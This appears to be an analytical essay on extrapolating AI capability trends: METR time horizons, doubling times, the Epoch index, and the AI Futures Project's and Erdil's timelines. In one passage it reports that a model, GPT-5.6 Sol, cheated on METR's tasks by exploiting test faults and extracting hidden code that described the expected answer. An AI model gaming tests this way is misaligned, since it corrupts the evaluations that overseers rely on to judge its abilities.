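Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is 0.5, it is a sixteenth.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's updated tasks. At that rate, the record would have been about 3.3 hours a year later. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of 12 hours, almost two doublings above that.

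The researchers had written that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024", and METR thought the newer pace might be a doubling every three to five months. That pace would have given 5 to 16 hours for February 2026, a range that includes the actual result. But the estimate relied on only six models, and when Kwa and colleagues left out their shortest tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the long-run rate. Keeping a seven-month doubling time as the main estimate was reasonable on the evidence they had, even though it turned out to be much too slow for the following year.

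### Which years to fit

METR (2026) published new estimates in January, based on 228 tasks, including more long ones than before. The doubling time depends heavily on which models the fit includes.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, updated tasks | Growth in a year at the updated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
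| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so it combined their old results with the new ones.)

From Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours, or one month of work, in early 2027 at the fastest of these rates and in early 2028 at the slowest. Kwa and colleagues originally projected that it would do so between late 2028 and early 2031.

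The record grew 12-fold between February 2025 and February 2026, which is between the rates for models since 2023 and since 2024. The 89-day figure doesn't count as a successful forecast of that growth, because METR calculated it at the end of the period from data that included 2025 models, and so most of the growth itself.

A fairer test starts from the last model in the fit, Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late November 2025 with a measured horizon of 5.3 hours. About ten weeks later, doubling every 196 days would give a horizon of 7 hours, doubling every 131 days would give 8 hours, and doubling every 89 days would give 9 hours. Opus 4.6's measured horizon was longer than all three. This favours the fastest rate, but it is only one model, and its measurement is uncertain.

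Part of the apparent acceleration also came from changing the tasks. On the updated tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later one made the trend line steeper. The change of tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days.

### How well METR can measure a change of pace

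A short window contains few models, and each model's horizon is a rough estimate. For a regression line through evenly spaced measurements with independent errors, the uncertainty of the slope is approximately:

standard error of slope = 3.5 × s / (T × √n)

Here, s is the typical error of one measurement, T is the length of the window, and n is the number of measurements. Halving the window, and with it the number of models, makes the slope about 2.8 times as uncertain.

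The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* compares GPT-4, from March 2023, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024. Claude was clearly more capable, yet METR's uncertainty ranges for the two models overlap substantially. The data can show a trend over several years without showing what happened in any particular year.

Measurements of the newest models depend on the longest tasks, which are also the hardest to time. METR's updated set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, warns that if the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025 (METR, 2026). *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks between one and four hours long in the original set, the range in which the best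 models improved in 2025.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had made the fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR (2026) then tested how much Opus 4.6's corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes depended on other choices. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Treating every task under 15 minutes as solved reduced it to 9 hours, because a few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve. Allowing for errors in the task lengths might reduce it by about 30%, although METR couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

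Even a 60% reduction would leave 4.8 hours, well above the 3.3 hours that the seven-month trend predicted. Progress was therefore faster than the trend under each of these adjustments, but by a smaller margin. At 7 hours, the record would be about one doubling ahead of the trend instead of two.

METR then began to run out of hard tasks. When it added Anthropic's Mythos preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. None of the tasks would take a person longer than about 30 hours. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. The model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

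*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* is a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The new evaluation includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that software can't check automatically. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. A trend in time horizons may therefore continue on programming tasks without describing progress on this kind of work.

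### What people expected

The table compares what the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected in spring 2026 with trends projected from 1.5 hours, the record when the survey opened.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Public, median | 3 hours |
| Experts, median | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters, median | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 5.8 hours |
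| Doubling every 89 days | 11 hours |

(METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, so the table applies the same doubling times to both.)

The experts' median is almost exactly what a forecaster would get by extending the seven-month trend and ignoring the acceleration, though the experts may have reached it in some other way. In early May the Mythos preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes. Another 10% increase would take the record past the experts' median, with more than seven months of the year left. The question has not yet resolved, but the median will be close only if the record hardly rises after May.

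The panel also forecast when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. A doubling every seven months would reach eight hours in about September 2027. The experts' medians imply a sharp slowdown after 2026, because going from 3.4 hours at the end of that year to eight hours at the end of 2030 would mean a doubling only about every three years. The two medians may come from different people, and some panelists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. Still, the experts didn't give much weight to the recent pace in either forecast.

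### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Progress has also sped up on measures other than the time horizon. Epoch AI found that the best score on its composite index rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch puts the pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), so the earlier pace must have been about 7 or 8 points a year.

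In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By this rule, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months, and the earlier pace means one about every eight months. This is similar to what METR found, but it is only limited confirmation because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had tested, and both measures mainly use tasks that software can score.

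The index offers some evidence on whether a faster pace lasts, since its newer rate has held for about two years. A forecast that continued the old rate from April 2024 would have been roughly 16 points too low by September 2026, or about three doublings of the time horizon by Naam's rule of thumb.

Progress may since have sped up again, at least at one company. In November 2026 METR reported on a study of Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought the use of AI in research probably explained most of the increase.

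The ratio depends on the baseline, just as a doubling time depends on the period used to fit it. METR acknowledged that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it was. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's improvement on public measures came from catching up with its competitors. A company that is catching up can double its own rate of progress without the best model improving any faster. On OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, the leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17% faster than Epoch's figure of 14.

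The study also included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and then continued at its earlier pace. The internal models make that harder to argue. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

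### Projecting further acceleration

A forecaster can also assume that the pace will keep increasing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did this in its 2025 scenario AI 2027. On its curve for time horizons, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Such a curve can rise extremely quickly. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the total time for any number of doublings never exceeds five years:

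6 months / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

The horizon would be infinite after five years. METR found that a constant doubling time fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which accelerates in this way. Such a curve is still worth considering because a machine that could do everything people can would presumably have no limit on the length of its tasks. But forecasters have very little data to estimate how quickly the doublings should shorten. METR notes that changing this one assumption in the AI Futures Project's later model can move the date of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

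Progress so far has been slower than the scenario predicted, as the AI Futures Project found when it graded its predictions for 2025. Readers were already comparing the scenario with actual progress in August 2025, in comments under tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that month, but the record was about 75%, and it had reached only 80.9% by the end of the year. One commenter also read the scenario's chart as predicting an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, and the Mythos preview scored 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026.

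The comparison differs on other measures. Mowshowitz thinks METR's finding about Anthropic puts AI's speedup of AI research several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Naam thinks the scenario is far too optimistic about ordinary work. Using data from inside the companies, he estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The scenario's curve is more than 100 times higher, partly because METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while real assignments are often neither.

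Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than projections of the METR trend imply. But OpenAI's results at lower success rates show faster progress. In March its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By autumn they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The length of task on which they succeed about a quarter of the time had therefore at least doubled in seven or eight months, which is close to METR's long-run rate or faster. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so this comparison is approximate.

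### Weighing a recent slope against a long one

The time-horizon series can be used to compare rules that a forecaster could have followed in March 2025, before the later data existed. The table starts from a time horizon of 60 minutes and uses a recent doubling time of four months, the middle of METR's early estimate. The middle option averages the doublings per year at the two rates.

| Rule | Forecast for February 2026 | Shortfall from 12 hours |
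|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour | 3.6 doublings |
| Long-run slope (seven months) | 3.3 hours | 1.9 doublings |
| Equal weight on both slopes | 5.1 hours | 1.2 doublings |
| Recent slope (four months) | 8 hours | 0.6 doublings |

The recent slope was the best choice here, but it was still too slow. That doesn't justify always using the most recent data. On MATH, the steepest available trend line was 15.5 points too high a year later, and the forecast improved when Steinhardt assumed a slowdown. AI 2027 assumed progress would be faster than the recent pace, and its projections have so far been too fast on the measures it covered. These cases are few and well known, so they can't show how often a change of pace lasts.

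Forecasters can reasonably start by giving the recent slope more weight when several models support it, it appears on more than one measure, and the forecast covers only the next few months. The long-run slope deserves more weight when the recent one depends on a few noisy points or on a changed set of tasks. Knowing what caused the acceleration also helps. Some forecasters attribute part of the faster growth in time horizons to developers' rapidly growing use of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Spending on reinforcement learning could grow very quickly while it was a small part of the total, but it can't keep outgrowing the rest of the budget once it is a large part.

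The choice matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. After one year, a four-month doubling time gives a horizon 2.4 times as long as a seven-month doubling time does, and after three years about 14 times as long. For a forecast several years ahead, publishing both figures is more informative than choosing one.

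## From trends in single fields to a date for general AI

After choosing a slope, a forecaster must still decide which level of the measure counts as general AI. The forecast date is when the trend line reaches that level. Past data can't show which level is right, because no system has reached general AI yet. AI Impacts made this choice by assuming that general AI would arrive once the median subfield reached human level.

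For a quantity that doubles at a steady pace, the calculation is short:

months until the threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current level)

Suppose the current level is a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, about the longest that METR can measure reliably. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, so reaching it takes about 7 doublings. The table compares several thresholds at doubling times of four months (roughly the recent pace) and seven months (the long-run pace).

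| Threshold | Working hours | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 167 | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| One year | 2,000 | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Three years | 6,000 | 8.6 | 34 months | 60 months |
| 100 years | 200,000 | 13.6 | 54 months | 95 months |

For thresholds of one to three work-years, the answer ranges from 28 to 60 months. Some forecasters would consider a much wider range of thresholds. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo writes that he doesn't know whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether a horizon of 100 years would be needed. He was asking only about the automation of programming, and he meant the 80% horizon, which is shorter. The Mythos preview's 80% horizon is 3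 hours 6 minutes, so a work-year is 9.3 doublings away, or 37 to 65 months.

When growth is fast, a wrong threshold changes the forecast date only a little. Tripling the threshold adds 6 months at the faster pace and 11 at the slower one. But this helps only if some time horizon is enough for general AI. METR's tasks cover only research and software engineering, so a system that could finish a year-long programming project might still be unable to nurse a patient. A forecaster could not predict when it would be able to from further doublings on the same tasks.

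### A threshold that moved

The AI Futures Project's forecasts centre on the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the 80% time horizon he thought this milestone required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

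The new threshold was only one cause. Kokotajlo had also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the group had added newly tested models to its data. At a constant rate, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours, the 80% record that April, to three work-years in 66 months if it doubled every 5.5 months, or in 48 if it doubled every four. Also lowering the threshold to one work-year reduces this to 42 months, so the faster doubling made about three times as much difference as the lower threshold. The project's own model is more complicated, but Eli Lifland's date for the same milestone also moved, from early 2032 to mid-2030, and the update mentions no new threshold for him.

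Kokotajlo moved his date earlier after Opus 4.6 because its measured time horizon supported a steeper trend and because the model impressed him enough to lower the threshold. Lowering the threshold for that reason can be legitimate, since using a model reveals things that test scores miss. But expert judgement, which trend extrapolation is supposed to replace, then still determines part of the answer.

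The group also forecasts general AI, which it defines as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table shows the two forecasters' median dates, mostly from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
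| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

(The group inferred the 2018 date from a 30% chance by 2040, and some of the early forecasts used other definitions. The April 2026 dates apply the group's statement that both medians had moved about a year and a half earlier.)

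Lifland moved his date 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025, then pushed it back four years by November 2025. Like the 13-year shift in the AI Impacts surveys, revisions this large count against the earlier forecasts. Some had little to do with new data. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that improvements to their model had changed their views more than the previous months' evidence had. The forecasts also depend on how time horizons are assumed to grow. Replacing accelerating growth with a constant doubling time, with Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, moved the date for the Automated Coder five years later, to 2034.

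### Replacing the time horizon

By August the group had doubts about the threshold itself. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

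months until the threshold = doubling time × log₂((threshold − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. These give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in about May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32, the value from the group's full model, adds less than four months.

The new measure makes the threshold less important, but nobody knows the starting value well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study's result, as roughly the lowest plausible uplift today. Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4 in an April survey. With his other estimates unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 puts the milestone 44 months away, and 4 puts it 13 months away. Forecasters may be able to measure current uplift better, but the time horizon needed for full automation will stay a guess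 until that automation happens.

The group made a separate forecast from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found encouraging. The agreement is weaker support than three independent results would be, because the same people chose the settings for each method. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured settings that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his settings for the full version.

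The August forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so if a government slows development, the late arrival of general AI won't show that the forecasts were wrong.

### The brain as a threshold

Older trend-based forecasts used the human brain's computing power as the threshold for general AI. Forecasters estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, then projected when computers would match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg pioneered the method. The table gives their dates as Kokotajlo and colleagues report them, along with the date from Cotra's Biological Anchors model.

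| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date for human-level AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 on supercomputers, 2030 on personal computers | 2010 passed without it |
| Moravec | 1999 | 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 2029 | Open |
| Legg | 2001 | 50% chance by 2028 | Open |
| Cotra | 2020 | Median of 2050, for AI as important as the Industrial Revolution | Open |

According to Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations per second and used Moore's law to project when general AI would arrive. AI researcher Ege Erdil estimates that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could together perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second at the end of 2024. That equals about 400,000 brains by Kurzweil's figure, yet general AI had not arrived, so matching the brain's computing power was not sufficient.

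Cotra's model addresses part of this problem. It estimates the computing power needed to train a system comparable to the brain, which is far more than running one requires, and it allows for better algorithms. Later models also included the effect of AI on AI research. One of them, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, originally gave 2040. Kokotajlo and colleagues say it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data, because computing power and algorithms improved faster than Davidson expected.

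Kokotajlo and colleagues think the brain-based method has a surprisingly good record compared with what most people at the time would probably have predicted. But the only date in the table that has passed was wrong. The remaining dates look good mainly to people who already expect general AI around 2030, as Kokotajlo and colleagues do. Even in 2028, the outcome will be weak evidence about Legg's forecast on its own, because he gave even odds. Kurzweil's forecast will be easier to judge, because he named a year and has kept to it for more than 25 years.

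### The same people, asked two ways

In all these comparisons, both the methods and the people using them differ. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a comparison within the same group of people, because its participants forecast some of the inputs to a trend model and also gave their own probabilities for transformative AI.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach bases its computing threshold on scaling laws instead of the brain. As more computing power brings a language model's loss closer to its minimum, the model's text becomes harder to tell from a person's. The approach assumes that if a judge can't distinguish an AI system's output from a human's, the system is as competent as the human at that task. The forecaster chooses how demanding the task must be and how much to allow for imperfect human judges, then uses the scaling law to estimate how much computing power would be enough.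 Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* (2023) treats this estimate as an upper bound, since developers may find a method that needs less.

To turn the requirement into a date, the model projects how much useful computing power developers will have:

effective computing power = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of simulations in which this amount has reached the requirement.

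Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute replaced Epoch's figures for spending and algorithmic progress with the tournament participants' forecasts and left the rest of the model unchanged.

| | Epoch's figures | Superforecasters' figures | Experts' figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial spending on the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
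| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
| Model's median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance by 2070 when asked directly | – | 3.75% | 16% |

The method changed the superforecasters' answer by a factor of 14 and the experts' by a factor of 4. Not everyone took the follow-up survey that asked for the probabilities directly, but when Hadshar ran the model for only those who did, it still gave higher probabilities than they had stated.

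The two answers may describe different events. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that raises world output in a year more than 15% above the highest previous annual total. The model estimates when developers could train a sufficiently capable system. Survey participants could expect such a system by 2070 and still doubt that factories, laws and customers would adapt quickly enough for that much growth.

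Participants may also have rejected the model's threshold. The minimum loss depends on the type of AI model and its training text, so approaching it may not mean approaching human reasoning. If the superforecasters thought transformative AI was impossible by 2070 unless the model was right, their two answers would be consistent with a 7% chance that it was right (3.75 / 53). For the experts, the figure would be about 25%.

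Another possibility is that participants hadn't worked out what their forecasts implied. Their answers about low probabilities weren't entirely consistent. During the tournament, the superforecasters' median chance of such growth by 2100 was 2.75%, lower than the 3.75% they later gave for 2070, even though 2100 allows 30 more years. They may have changed their minds between surveys, but differences this small probably don't reflect careful calculation.

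Better inputs wouldn't settle the matter either. The superforecasters' median for the largest training run of 2024 was $35 million, below Epoch's $60 million estimate for 2023. Some participants had argued that training costs were stuck around $10 million or that technology companies were cutting back. Hadshar found that spending growth explained more of the gap between the superforecasters' model results and Epoch's than any other input did. At 11% a year, spending takes 22 years to grow tenfold, compared with 8 years at 34%.

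Correcting the spending forecast would make the model's date earlier, but it wouldn't show whether the model has the right threshold. Epoch warns against reading the results as its overall view. The comparison shows that the choice of method can matter more than the choice of forecasters. Neither forecast has resolved, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer 53% to 3.75%.

### From benchmark scores to real work

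People can also agree about a trend but disagree about what it means for general AI. According to Epoch AI, this kind of disagreement is a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Erdil expects general AI later than Lifland does, partly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to when it will arrive.

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work. He asks which trend could justify a much earlier date, since no benchmark measures the ability to automate remote jobs. Projecting labour's share of the American economy would give a century or more. He considers revenue the most reliable choice, and estimates the threshold from wages:

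- American workers earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that people can do from home.
- The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a simple global estimate is $30 trillion.
- Other countries have fewer such jobs, so he reduces the estimate to $20 trillion.

Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years at a constant growth rate, but would take centuries if it rose by the same dollar amount each year. Erdil chose a middle course in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. He used internet companies as a precedent, since their revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s but, after adjusting for inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000.

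The AI Futures Project has made a similar projection from AI companies' revenue, with a threshold of $100 trillion. Starting from about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing 4.1-fold a year, revenue would reach that threshold around the end of 2031. It would reach Erdil's lower threshold only about a year sooner. But if growth slowed by 30% with each doubling, reaching even $20 trillion would take about 39 years. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how long revenue growth will last, and the choice of threshold makes little difference.

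Revenue has so far grown faster than Erdil's argument suggests. Leading AI companies' revenue rose 4.8-fold in 2025, and Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic's was still growing about tenfold a year. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but it doesn't rule out a later one, since internet revenue grew quickly for a decade before it slowed.

Erdil also argues that AI's cost advantage shrinks as the work becomes more like ordinary human work. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at tasks such as online research. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. In early 2025, AI companies earned only about $10,000 a year for each top-end chip or its equivalent. That figure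 had not risen since ChatGPT came out, although the models had improved greatly.

Lifland and his colleagues put more weight on programming, where they see AI already changing real work. They note that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, reached an annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion within nine months of its release. They also cite Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one is a median from heavy users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean. Lifland and his colleagues expect employees to overestimate the benefit, but point out that a constant bias wouldn't explain such a rapid rise.

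Faster programming speeds up research by a smaller factor. METR (2026) uses a standard economic formula for the case in which AI speeds up only the coding:

research speedup = (coding speedup)^β

β is the share of their time researchers spend on coding. If β is one half, an eightfold gain in coding multiplies research output by about 2.8. The formula assumes that extra code can partly substitute for other work. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, output would rise only about 1.8-fold.

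Benchmarks can miss much of that other work. RE-Bench was designed to track the automation of AI research, but Epoch AI calls its tasks "clean", with quick feedback and little happening in parallel, whereas real projects can involve millions of lines of code. Erdil expects automating AI research to be about as hard as automating remote work in general. He thinks shortages of data and computing power for experiments would limit progress even with unlimited AI researchers. He still gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months without much more computing power.

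The AI Futures Project has accepted part of this argument. For its December 2025 model, the group added the computing power needed for experiments, which it had previously left out, and lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. With Lifland's settings, these changes delayed the projected arrival of a superhuman programmer by about three years. He then moved his own forecast for the Automated Coder later still, to allow for data shortages and errors in the model.

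Each forecaster gives the other's view some chance of being right. Erdil gave about a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years. In December 2025 Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was 2032, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.
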